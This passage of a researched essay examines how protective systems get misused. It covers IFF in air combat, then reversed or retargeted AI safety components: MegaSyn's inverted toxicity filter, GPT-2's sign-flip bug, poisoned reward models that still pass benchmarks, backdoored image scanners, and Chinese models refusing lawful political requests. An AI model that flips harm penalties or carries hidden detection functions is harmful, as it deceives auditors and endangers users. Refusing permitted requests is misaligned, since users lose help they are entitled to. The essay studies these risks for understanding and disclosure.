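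Even a perfect match identifies only the type of aircraft. During the Cold War, the type usually showed which side an aircraft was on, but in 1991 Iraq and France fought on opposite sides with some of the same French-made aircraft. The American services agreed that no single measurement would be enough and that they would have to combine several.

### Identification as a limit on range

A crew can use a missile only as far as it can identify the target, lock a radar onto it and reach it:

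usable range = the smallest of (identification range, radar range, missile range)

An F-4 crew identifying targets by eye could engage only within two or three miles, and a longer-ranged missile would not have changed that. Combat Tree raised the identification range to 60 miles. The radar or the missile then set the limit. Cadillac 1's radar, for example, could not lock onto a MiG until it was about 10 miles away.

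The army's Patriot missile had the same problem on a larger scale. In Europe, its range would have covered the strips of airspace reserved for ground-based missiles and nearly all the airspace that fighters patrolled. Confining it to the strips wasted much of the range that justified its price, but letting it fire further risked hitting friendly fighters. Patriot crews could not confirm on their own that an aircraft was hostile, and the networks that carried this information to them could become overloaded in a large battle. In the early 1990s, the American services were testing whether better identification would let missiles and fighters share airspace.

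In the 1991 Gulf War, American F-15C fighters had non-cooperative identification equipment, and AWACS radar aircraft watched the sky continuously. Higby argues that this combination improved identification enough for commanders to let F-15C pilots fire beyond visual range, if they had established that the target was hostile and that no friendly aircraft were nearby. American pilots made at least five kills at such ranges during the war, and possibly 16, compared with four documented kills by all air forces in earlier wars.

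The success was partly due to the Iraqis not taking evasive action when a radar locked onto them. In January 1999 two Iraqi MiG-25s entered a no-fly zone and aimed their radars at American fighters. The fighters fired six long-range missiles at them, and all six missed.

### Whether the purpose changed

The official record does not support the idea of a steady shift from protection to attack. A US War Department manual of 1943 called the ability to tell friend from foe the first requirement in warfare, which covers both purposes. In 1944 the British used German transponders to hunt German aircraft. In 1985 a committee of the House of Representatives complained that missiles had got ahead of identification technology and suggested buying them more slowly until the technology caught up. The Office of Technology Assessment objected to tying a weapon's range to its identification range, because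 the limit would apply even when the tactical situation made the target's identity obvious.

By 1993, after the deaths in the Gulf, the emphasis had moved towards protection. The Office of Technology Assessment treated the other benefits of an identification device as comparatively small, though it noted that such a device might allow attacks at longer range. These few American documents suggest that officials stressed whichever problem had troubled them most recently.

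Identification serves both purposes because it informs the decision whether to shoot. For a carrier's defenders, a device that recognises friends also leaves everyone else exposed to attack. Area defenders already give unknown aircraft the benefit of the doubt, so recognising friends adds little, and identification can help them fight only by finding enemies. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that without a way to recognise enemies, they would in the extreme case never shoot at anything.

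### Does finding enemies protect friends?

Supporters of better identification can reply that a crew that knows which aircraft are hostile has less reason to fire at the others. This is true of each shot, but crews may also fire more often. The expected number of friendly aircraft hit depends on both:

friends hit = shots that hit × chance that the target is friendly

Suppose crews make 10 successful shots and each target has a 20% chance of being friendly. They will hit two friends on average. If better identification cuts the chance to 5%, they will hit an average of two friends in 40 successful shots, so friends are safer only if the number of successful shots grows less than fourfold. Extra shots would be a form of risk compensation, but they might still be worthwhile, because a destroyed enemy aircraft cannot attack anyone else. Trigger 4, for example, might have survived if Cadillac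 1 had completed its first attack.

To separate the two effects, investigators would need a record of every encounter, including those in which nobody fired. The record would have to show what the equipment indicated, what the rules allowed and what the target really was. Investigators could then measure the protection by counting the times a crew was ready to fire but held back because the equipment identified a friend, and the added freedom to attack by counting the shots that the rules would have forbidden without the equipment. Comparing equipped and unequipped crews on the same missions would help rule out other causes.

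The published figures fall well short of this. Higby's totals for Vietnam count shots but not the times crews held their fire. In the Gulf War, Air Force F-15Cs fired 67 Sparrows and shot down 23 aircraft with them, while Navy and Marine fighters fired 21 and shot down one. But the F-15Cs may have had more or better opportunities. That war had no friendly-fire losses in the air, which is consistent with the supporters' argument, but strict rules and control of the sky could also explain it.

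For civilians, the answer also depends on which aircraft the equipment can tell apart. Jet-engine modulation could stop a crew from mistaking an airliner for a fighter. It would do much less to protect a Boeing 757 flying where the crew expected military transports.

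## AI safety components turned to harmful ends

Combat Tree found North Vietnamese fighters through a device meant to protect them. AI safety components can also serve harmful ends, in two ways. In reversal, someone uses a detector of harm to seek harm, which requires only a copy of the detector. In retargeting, someone changes what a component detects or refuses. This matters most when that person controls a system that many other people already use.

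### Changing a minus sign

Many AI systems search through a huge number of options for the one with the highest score. To keep the search away from dangerous options, a designer can subtract a penalty for harm:

score = usefulness − λ × harm

Here λ (the Greek letter lambda) sets how heavily harm counts. If someone changes the minus to a plus, the search looks for harm instead. Take three invented options, with λ equal to 1:

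| Option | Usefulness | Harm | Usefulness − harm | Usefulness + harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| C | 1 | 9 | −8 | 10 |

When the score is usefulness − harm, the search picks A. Changing the minus sign to a plus makes it pick B, which is harmful and also works well. Reversing the whole score, to harm − usefulness, would make it pick C, which is harmful but good for little else. The most dangerous reversal therefore changes only the sign on harm.

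A reversed search works better with a detector that scores harm on a fine scale than with one that gives only a yes or no, because it can use the scores to tell which of two harmful options is worse and move towards it. Any protective detector that grades or locates its targets could be reversed, including a weapon's system for recognising civilians.

### The inverted toxicity filter

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss government conference on chemical and biological threats invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new medicines, to speak about how such software might be misused. Ekins, the company's chief executive, published an article about the result in 2022 with Fabio Urbina and two other colleagues, and reproduces it in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. They admit that they had never thought about misuse before.

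The company's program, MegaSyn, designs and scores molecules. It normally rewards a predicted effect on a disease and penalises predicted toxicity. For the conference, the team had it reward both. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the range the team had set. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the program predicted would be more toxic than those weapons. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the work took a little programming, open data and a 2015 Mac.

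Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, notes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a search, not that the new molecules were toxic. The predictions the search kept may also be too high, because selecting the highest of many imperfect predictions tends to select overestimates. The known weapons in the output show that the search could find dangerous molecules, but not how many of the 40,000 were dangerous.

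The article attracted much official attention. Ekins lists meetings with White House staff, a phone call from the FBI, and a talk to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on chemical weapons materials. In 2023 he and his co-authors published ten recommendations, including ethical training for computing students and waiting lists for access to risky software. The 2026 review still describes the implications for governance as unsettled.

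### The sign error of 2019

An earlier reversal happened by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 to continue passages of text in a cheerful tone. People picked the best of four continuations at a time. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate a text, and then trained GPT-2 to earn high predicted ratings.

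A model trained on ratings alone can drift into nonsense that happens to score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting:

R = r − β × d

In this formula, r is the predicted rating, d measures how much more likely the text is under the new model than under the original, and β is the weight of the penalty on d. GPT-2 received the highest reward for text that people would like and that still read like ordinary English.

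During one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. That sounds as if it should have made matters worse. It makes sense if the first reversal applied to the whole of R, penalty included, so that the second one put the penalty right again:

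| Version | Formula | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | r − β × d | Fluent text that people like |
| Whole reward reversed | −r + β × d | Disliked text that drifts away from English |
| Penalty reversed as well | −r − β × d | Fluent text that people dislike |

The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, but GPT-2 quickly learned to write only such text. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the training had finished. OpenAI suggested a remedy borrowed from Toyota's factories, where workers can pull a cord to stop the production line. With a similar mechanism, any rater who saw a problem could have halted the training.

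Like MegaSyn, the reversed GPT-2 was effective because the other part of its score still worked. The penalty intended to keep good text readable had the same effect on bad text.

### Reversing a reward model on purpose

Reward models are now common, and developers often download one that somebody else has trained. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested how easily further training could reverse one. They trained copies of two leading open reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers, either all about medicine or all about money. In each pair, they labelled the harmful advice as the better answer.

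They then tested the models on 799 new pairs covering eight subjects, from home repairs to law. The original models never preferred the harmful answer. The retrained ones preferred it in about 88–98% of pairs, although each one's retraining data included harmful advice on only one subject. As a control, the researchers trained another copy to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. It chose the harmful answer in just under 10% of pairs, so further training did some damage by itself but did not reverse the model's preferences.

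An ordinary quality check might not catch the reversal. On a standard test of reward models, one of the two originals scored 83.8%, and its reversed versions scored about 79%, still ahead of the other original. Scores on the safety part of the test fell further, from 96% to 90% or 85%, but a buyer could easily mistake those for the normal scores of a slightly worse model. Testing on a hundred pairs of good and bad advice would have exposed the reversal at once.

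It was also incomplete. On broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the reversed versions of that model preferred harmful answers in only 17% or 37% of pairs. A reward model doesn't write answers, so it can do harm only if someone uses it to train another model or to choose among that model's answers. Puri and Prakash call open reward models a plausible target for tampering, which doesn't mean anyone has tampered with one.

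### A scanner with a hidden purpose

Retargeting changes the list a safety component checks against and keeps the sign the same. Several governments have wanted phones to check pictures for known images of child abuse before a messaging app encrypts them, because nobody can check them afterwards. The usual method is perceptual hashing, in which a program converts each picture into a string of numbers, its hash, so that similar pictures have similar hashes. The phone compares the hash with a stored list and flags the picture if the distance to any entry is below a threshold, so cropping or recompressing an illegal picture doesn't hide it.

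The phone stores hashes of the illegal pictures because storing the pictures themselves would be a crime in many countries. As a result, the phone's owner cannot tell which pictures the scanner detects. Whoever controls the list of hashes could add one for a protest poster, and the scanner would detect the poster just as well.

Supporters reply that the scanner finds only copies of known pictures, and that an independent body can inspect the originals behind the list. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) showed that this inspection is not enough. They trained ten scanners, each to find copied pictures and also to recognise one chosen person. Adding a single entry to the list switched on the second function, and the picture behind that entry would look to an inspector like any other illegal one. They used photographs of dogs in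 place of illegal pictures.

| Median result | Ordinary scanner | Scanner with hidden function |
|---|---|---|
| Copied pictures found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Copy matches that were correct | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| New photographs of the chosen person flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Matches to that person that were correct | 8.4% | 48.0% |

The hidden function barely affected ordinary performance. The altered scanners could not recognise other people, so an inspector who tested them on random faces would have found nothing odd. In a simulation with 1.4 million everyday pictures, they raised slightly fewer false alarms than the ordinary scanners.

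Accuracy varied considerably among the ten targets, and the 48% figure would not hold for a whole population because, as with silent aircraft, it depends on how rare the target is. The altered scanners wrongly matched about 83 of every million photographs. In a billion photographs of other people, they would produce about 83,000 false matches. If the target appeared in another 100 photographs, they would find only about 67 of them. A match would therefore be useless as proof of identity, but the scanners would still be a powerful way to search a billion private photographs, because an ordinary face-recognition program could sort through the roughly 83,000 they flagged.

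Only a powerful attacker could do this. Jain and colleagues assume an attacker who supplies the scanning program, perhaps under a government mandate, can add to the list, and can see the flagged pictures. A thief or a hostile foreign power would rarely have all three abilities. IFF was exploited by its users' enemies, whereas the danger in scanning comes from the system's own supplier.

### Refusals that depend on the country

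Refusal training also works from a list of requests that a model should decline. The same procedure can train a model to refuse to help someone make a poison or to refuse to help someone write a petition.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or endangers national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering such a service to the public. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the required registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

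In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five between 0% and 2.8%. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

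The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. The Chinese models may have been weaker overall, since most of the models in the study date from 2023, but that would not explain this difference. The Chinese model that refused least was also the only one released before the rules took effect, which is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, though a single model is weak evidence.

A more recent experiment comes closer to isolating politics. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and produced three versions of each, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The table gives the share of English-language requests that four Chinese and four American models refused:

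| Developer | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused otherwise identical requests about Chinese cities, so general caution cannot explain the difference.

The American models also refused more often when the setting was China. A model might decline out of concern for the user, since organising a petition there can be dangerous. This explanation fits the Chinese models less well, because they also refused many requests that supported the government. Across all three settings, they refused 24% of these requests when the user only wanted to express an opinion and 54% when the user wanted to organise others. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors there also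 cared more about collective action than about criticism.

The Chinese models also refused more than that priority would require, including 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising about 95% of the time. Companies may consider unnecessary refusals safer than the risk of being punished for allowing too much.

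Counting refusals can also miss censorship. In 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, the models avoided the request without openly refusing it, for instance by pointing the user to official channels.

None of these studies proves that refusal training was the cause. Some of the blocking happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek on 646 sensitive topics, reports that the service sometimes returned an error message instead of an answer. A model can also pick up a political slant from its training text. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that researchers found two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

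It is also hard to tell a political refusal from an overcautious one. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) replaced politically sensitive requests by asking models whether they could answer questions about the same topics. They counted refusals as censorship, because the question asked for nothing harmful, and found some in most of the seven models they tested. But imprecise safety training might also make a model refuse a question just because it mentions a massacre. Liu and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence because its requests are identical except for the place.

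### Whether the safety component is to blame

One way to judge how much a component contributes to misuse is to ask what a misuser could have done without it. Nearly everything would still have been possible without the toxicity filter. Ekins and his colleagues trained their models on public data, and they describe their software as similar to readily available open-source programs. Part of the reversed score came from a model for designing medicines, which was not a safety feature. Removing toxicity filters from drug design would hardly hinder a poisoner, but more drug candidates with dangerous side effects would reach the laboratory, and perhaps patients.

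The amount of work saved is harder to judge, because someone must also make the substance, test it and deliver it. A program that finds molecules instantly saves at most the work of finding them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what looked possible in theory. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process. Both can be right, because a faster first step helps only those who can manage the rest. A misuser also doesn't need software to find weapons that are already known.

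The phone scanner contributes much more to the harm. A government can easily obtain face recognition, but not access to the private pictures on millions of encrypted phones. The scanner provides that access, which the hidden function then exploits. Without the scanner, the government would have to break into phones one at a time or weaken the encryption.

Refusal training falls between the two. China censored the internet long before language models existed, and it began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. A government without refusal training could still block websites and filter keywords. Refusal training makes censorship more flexible, because a model can recognise a forbidden subject even when the text contains none of the listed keywords. It may also extend censorship further. A filter on a company's servers affects only that company's service, whereas Liu and colleagues note that a restriction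 trained into a model remains in copies of the model. Censorship through refusals is also harder to observe, because outsiders can count deleted posts but only the user sees a refusal.

But developers would have this power even if they had never trained models to refuse dangerous requests. The same method teaches a model to be polite or to write cheerful stories, and it could also teach a model to refuse political requests. Safety work may provide an excuse, though, because a political refusal looks much like the safety refusals that users have learned to expect.

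### Whether to publish

Knowing how a safeguard works can also help people defeat it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a risk of research into the inner workings of AI models. Researchers who discover a way to misuse a safety component therefore have to decide how much to reveal.

Ekins and his colleagues chose to publish only a partial warning. They stopped before narrowing down the results, and the Swiss institute that ran the conference approved the article before they submitted it. They had left out details, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut more. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the article as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to discover drugs. Yet in later slides Ekins asks whether they should have published it at all, and whether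 researchers should weigh the risks before they begin such work.

The argument for secrecy is strongest when few people have thought of the misuse and nobody can fix it. Ekins and his colleagues had spent decades in the field without considering it, so the article may have given the idea to others. But the people who could guard against the misuse had probably not considered it either.

Computer security specialists have argued about the same question for much longer. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the case for openness to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military code should remain safe even if the enemy captured the system. An attacker may find a flaw that nobody has published. Publication brings in more people to look for flaws, presses the owner to repair them and teaches other designers what to avoid. Hall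 and colleagues accept that secrecy can slow an attacker, but they object to relying on it. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the faults promptly.

Specialists usually compromise by telling the owner of a flawed system first and the public after there has been time to repair it. This works badly for an inverted toxicity filter, because no repair will make a toxic molecule harmless. Encrypted IFF follows Kerckhoffs's rule because its owners can change a compromised key, but a method for finding poisons has no equivalent. Publishing the general danger while withholding the details was reasonable, since officials needed only the warning and the details would have been more useful to someone seeking to misuse the method.

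Openness is more useful in the case of the scanner. A supplier able to build a hidden function would probably not need a published paper to think of it, but inspectors who had read only the official description would have checked the list and missed the program. Publishing measurements of political refusals carries even less risk and shows users what a model is withholding.

Ekins and his co-authors also proposed verifying users before giving them access to the software, limiting the number of molecules each user may generate, and offering an online service that avoids toxic designs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought such rules would be premature until someone showed that the technology would actually help to build a weapon. Someone intent on misuse could also turn to open-source programs, as with language models.

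## Marking civilians and protected sites

Someone can misuse a list of hospitals without changing it, whereas they would have to reverse a toxicity filter to misuse it. The coordinates that let a pilot avoid a hospital also let a pilot find it. Encryption helps less with such a list than with IFF, because an air force shares its keys only with its own side, while a hospital has to identify itself to the forces that might bomb it.

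### The UN's list in Syria

In 2014 OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, set up an arrangement in Syria that it called deconfliction. Aid organisations could send OCHA the coordinates of hospitals, schools, warehouses and other sites. OCHA emailed these to foreign forces operating in Syria, which came to include the US-led coalition, Russia and Turkey. It did not send them to the Syrian government but expected Russia, the government's ally, to pass them on. According to The Century Foundation, an American research institute, the list had 778 sites by late 2018.

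The law of war protects hospitals whether or not they are on a list. OCHA's list was supposed to prevent mistakes, and it also made it harder for an attacker to claim that a strike was a mistake. In April 2018, 12 organisations with 60 clinics in the northwest joined because they hoped the list would deter attacks, although they did not trust Russia or Syria to obey the law. Others joined because many donors would not support a medical facility that was not on the list.

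A year later, Syrian government forces began a Russian-backed offensive in the northwest. New York Times reporters identified 182 listed sites and found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them (15%), all hospitals or clinics, between April and December 2019. Their article also appeared in Asharq Al-Awsat as *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*. The reporters relied on data from five relief groups and on public statements, so the percentage may not hold for the whole list.

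The UN Secretary-General appointed a Board of Inquiry to examine seven incidents. Hamza, in *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, reproduces much of the summary that the UN released in April 2020. The Board thought it "highly probable" that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out four of the attacks, but it did not have enough evidence for a firm conclusion. The table shows four of the seven incidents:

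| Site | OCHA sent the coordinates to | Date of attack | Likely attacker, according to the Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakaya health centre | Russia, January 2019 | 3 May 2019 | Syrian government (highly probable) |
| Kafr Nabutha health centre | Russia, March 2018 | 7 May 2019 | Syrian government and its allies (plausible) |
| Nayrab refugee camp | US-led coalition and Turkey, April 2018 | 14 May 2019 | Opposition groups (probable) |
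| Ariha child protection centre | Russia, September 2018 | 28 July 2019 | Syrian government or its allies (highly probable) |

Russia received accurate coordinates for the two health centres and the child protection centre. The Board could not establish whether the Syrian government received them. At Nayrab, where 11 people died, the Board found no sign that the opposition groups had the coordinates, so the groups probably did not use the list to avoid or target the site.

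### Whether the list guided the attacks

Attackers may hit a listed hospital without having used the list to find it. In May 2019, Mark Lowcock, then head of OCHA, raised the possibility that attackers were using the list, asking the Security Council why an aid group would share a hospital's location "if that information is simply being used to target the hospital". According to Daily Sabah (2019), he told the Council the following month that he had written to Russia to ask how it used the coordinates. Lowcock also noted that many listed sites other than hospitals had not been attacked. This suggests that the attackers were choosing hospitals, but it does not show how they located them.

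The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* criticises the Board for not examining the link between the list and the attacks, and argues that the evidence for it is strong. One of its witnesses, who ran the last hospital in besieged Aleppo in 2016, refused to share the hospital's location and believes this is why it survived. He may be right, but one hospital's survival cannot show what would have happened if he had shared its location.

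Evidence also suggests that the attackers had other ways of finding hospitals. One relief organisation gave the UN coordinates that were about 765 metres off, but its hospital was still bombed in May 2019. The listed coordinates alone could not have led a pilot to it. Several aid workers told The New York Times they had always assumed that Russia and Syria could find hospitals without the list.

A comparison of listed and unlisted clinics would help. A Syrian American Medical Society official counted 22 medical facilities attacked in roughly the first month of the offensive, of which nine (41%) were on the list. Listed clinics were therefore more likely to be hit than unlisted ones if they made up less than 41% of all clinics in the area, and less likely if they made up more. The Syrian Network for Human Rights counted six listed clinics among 24 attacked, which would lower that threshold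 to 25%. Neither count can show whether listed clinics were hit at a higher rate unless we also know how many of the area's clinics were listed. Even a higher rate might only mean that larger hospitals, which were more tempting targets, were also more likely to join the list.

The list clearly failed to protect many hospitals, but nobody has shown that it made the attacks more likely or more accurate.

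### Repairing a list that attackers can read

The Board recommended sending the coordinates directly to every party, including the Syrian government, unless an aid organisation objected for security reasons. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre thought this would only give more information to the likely attackers. The disagreement is about whether the bombing was careless or deliberate, since wider sharing can prevent accidents but not deliberate attacks.

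Allen Weiner and Bailey Ulbricht discuss some alternatives in Articles of War's *Humanitarian Notification Systems & Intentional Attacks Against Hospitals*. The UN could stop sending the list to a party that attacks hospitals, or it could blur the locations, though this would make it harder for a careful pilot to know which building to spare. The UN could instead concentrate on accountability and keep proof that each party had received the coordinates. In Open Society Justice Initiative's *Hospital Attacks in Syria*, lawyers use such a notification in a complaint against Russia over a hospital bombed in May 2019. This may help to establish responsibility after an attack, but it can't protect the patients who were in the hospital.

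Changes to a list can also reveal information. If fighters take over a listed warehouse, it loses its protection and the aid organisation may want to take it off the list. But the other side would learn from the removal that something had changed. Chatham House, a British research institute, describes a remedy in which administrators update the whole list at regular intervals and give no reasons for individual removals.

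A missing entry can also become an excuse for a strike. After the Saudi-led coalition struck a detention facility in Yemen in 2022, its officials argued that nobody had notified them of the site. But a civilian building keeps its legal protection whether or not anyone has listed it. Adding more sites does not solve this problem. The Yemen list grew to more than 28,000 entries, including cement factories, and Chatham House doubts that any military can use that many properly.

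### An emblem for computers

Many Syrian hospitals responded to the attacks by taking down their red cross or red crescent emblems and moving into basements or caves. Like pilots who switched off their transponders, they judged that identifying themselves was more dangerous than hiding.

A hospital's computers have no comparable sign. Someone attacking over a network may see only an address and not know that the machine belongs to a hospital. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is therefore developing a digital emblem. *Digital Emblems* (Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) defines such an emblem as a way for an asset to signal that it should receive protection under a particular set of rules.

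ADEM, a design in a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, uses digital signatures to mark protected servers, because anyone could copy a picture of a red cross. An aid organisation creates a secret private key and a matching public key, then uses the private key to sign a list of its protected addresses. An authority such as a government signs a statement confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine aid organisation. A military operator can then check both signatures and decide whether to trust the authority. A criminal who copied the signed list and statement to another server would gain nothing, because that server's address would not be on the list.

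Unlike a captured IFF key, the public key lets people check an emblem but not forge one. Enemies can therefore verify each other's emblems without sharing secrets.

Operators also have to be able to check for an emblem without revealing that an attack may be coming, or many would not check at all. The check therefore has to look like ordinary internet traffic, so the hospital cannot tell a careful soldier from a criminal who is collecting targets. A program could search the internet for emblems and compile a list of hospitals much faster than the UN did in Syria.

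The added danger depends on how easily attackers could already identify the computers. A hospital's public website gives its name, so an emblem there reveals little. An aid organisation's database may have an address that does not reveal its purpose, so marking it could tell attackers a great deal. Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the emblem voluntary, letting an organisation mark only some of its systems and giving each emblem an expiry date. But withdrawing an emblem does not erase any copy an attacker has saved. The emblem also does not itself block attacks, so a marked computer still needs the same defences.

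The digital emblem was still in development in 2026. Governments and Red Cross organisations had encouraged the work in a resolution, but Ermert's *DIEM* reports that a dispute over who should be entitled to use the emblem delayed the start of the IETF's work. The IETF approved a working group in May 2025 and scheduled a final review of the requirements for that November, but they were still a draft in June 2026. The ICRC launched the next phase of its project in July, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026), and is still discussing with governments how the emblem would fit into the law of war.

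### Weapons that hold fire

A list or an emblem works only if someone checks it before an attack. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose building the check into the weapon, to prevent both humanitarian errors and friendly fire. Their "minimally-just" AI would recognise protected symbols, protected sites and signals of surrender. A missile might check its camera view for these as it approached, and turn away if it recognised a red cross. The AI would veto some attacks that humans had ordered, but it would not choose targets or decide whether an attack was justified.

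The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, software that checks each proposed attack before the weapon fires. It compares the attack with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, written as prohibitions and obligations, and blocks any attack that would violate them.

The governor therefore needs much more information about the situation. A hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to harm the enemy, but normally only after they have ignored a warning. A camera can detect the red cross on the roof, but it cannot establish whether anyone gave the warning. The minimal version avoids such questions by holding fire whenever it recognises the symbol. However, it does not protect an unmarked hospital in a basement, or most civilians, who wear no symbol.

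Enemies could exploit that simplicity by painting red crosses on ammunition stores. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned attacks are aimed by mistake at marked hospitals. The weapon recognises 8 of them, but it also wrongly holds fire in 2% of the other 990 attacks, or about 20. The feature is worthwhile if hitting a hospital is more than 2.5 times as bad as sparing a lawful target. Now suppose the enemy paints red crosses on 100 of the lawful targets and the weapon spares 80 of those. It now wrongly spares about 98 targets in all, so the feature is worthwhile only if hitting a hospital is more than about 12 times as bad. Many people would still consider it worthwhile, but a commander whose troops are under fire might not.

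Commanders may also switch the feature off. Even without any painted crosses, the weapon held fire 28 times, 20 of them by mistake, and crews would remember those mistakes. Arkin's design lets a human override the governor but makes that person take responsibility. A record of overrides would discourage casual ones, provided someone outside the unit examined it.

Someone could also reverse the recogniser so that the weapon seeks red crosses. This would add little danger for a large hospital whose location an attacker already knows. It would threaten ambulances more, because they move and a cheap drone could search for them this way along a road.

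### AI that recommends targets

AI already plays a large part in choosing targets. The US military's Maven system, made by Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. According to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and in March 2026 the Pentagon made it a permanent programme.

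The evidence so far does not show that such systems protect civilians. Supporters argue that they can, because software does not get angry or frightened and can take in more information than a person. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of AI in American targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, because the US government also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, the year Maven began. Mistaken targeting in Somalia also predates Maven, since an American strike in 2016 killed up to 22 members of friendly forces.

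The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025) links military AI to higher casualties in recent wars, but armies may use AI most in their most intense campaigns, which would kill many civilians anyway. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports concerns about semi-autonomous warfare after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, was used in nearly all the strikes, but that does not by itself show that it chose the school.

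The concern about speed has a stronger basis. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026) warns that AI can generate targets faster than people can properly check them. A team that needs an hour for each target can check 24 in a day. If the system proposes 100, the team must either spend less than 15 minutes on each or leave most of them alone. Critics raised the same problem at a Washington hearing in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

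### Whether estimates of harm restrain attacks

Before a planned strike, military staff often estimate how many civilians it would kill. They consider the weapon, the building and the number of people likely to be inside, and software can speed up the calculation. A high estimate may persuade a commander to cancel the strike, use a smaller bomb or wait until the building is empty. Without an estimate, the commander might not know that a less harmful option existed.

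But an estimate can also make a strike easier to approve. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed permission from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved them all. The rule may still have led commanders to change or drop other plans to stay within the limit. But staff also learn from such a limit how much harm they can cause without asking.

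Both arguments can be true because, as with shots at possibly friendly aircraft, an increase in strikes can outweigh a reduction in harm per strike. If better estimates cut the average from 3 deaths per strike to 1, but faster planning raises the number of strikes from 20 to 100, deaths rise from 60 to 100. The estimates' effect depends on what the military would have done without them. If it would have carried out all 100 strikes anyway, with 3 deaths in each, the estimates saved 200 lives. If it carried out the extra 80 only because the estimates were low enough, they helped cause the 80 deaths from those strikes.

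A limit also tends to let through strikes whose harm the staff have underestimated. Suppose that ten strikes would each kill 6 civilians, but the staff estimate 3 deaths for five of them and 9 for the other five. A commander with a limit of 5 approves the first five and rejects the rest, expecting 15 deaths, but the approved strikes cause 30. The estimates were right on average across all ten strikes, so a test before the war might not have revealed the problem.

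Investigators could detect it only by comparing the estimates for approved strikes with independent counts of the dead. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues that the Pentagon should have to pause after grave civilian harm, allow an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. Members of Congress have begun to propose rules for military AI, but *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that important gaps in civilian protection remain.

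## Why equipped forces still shoot down their own aircraft

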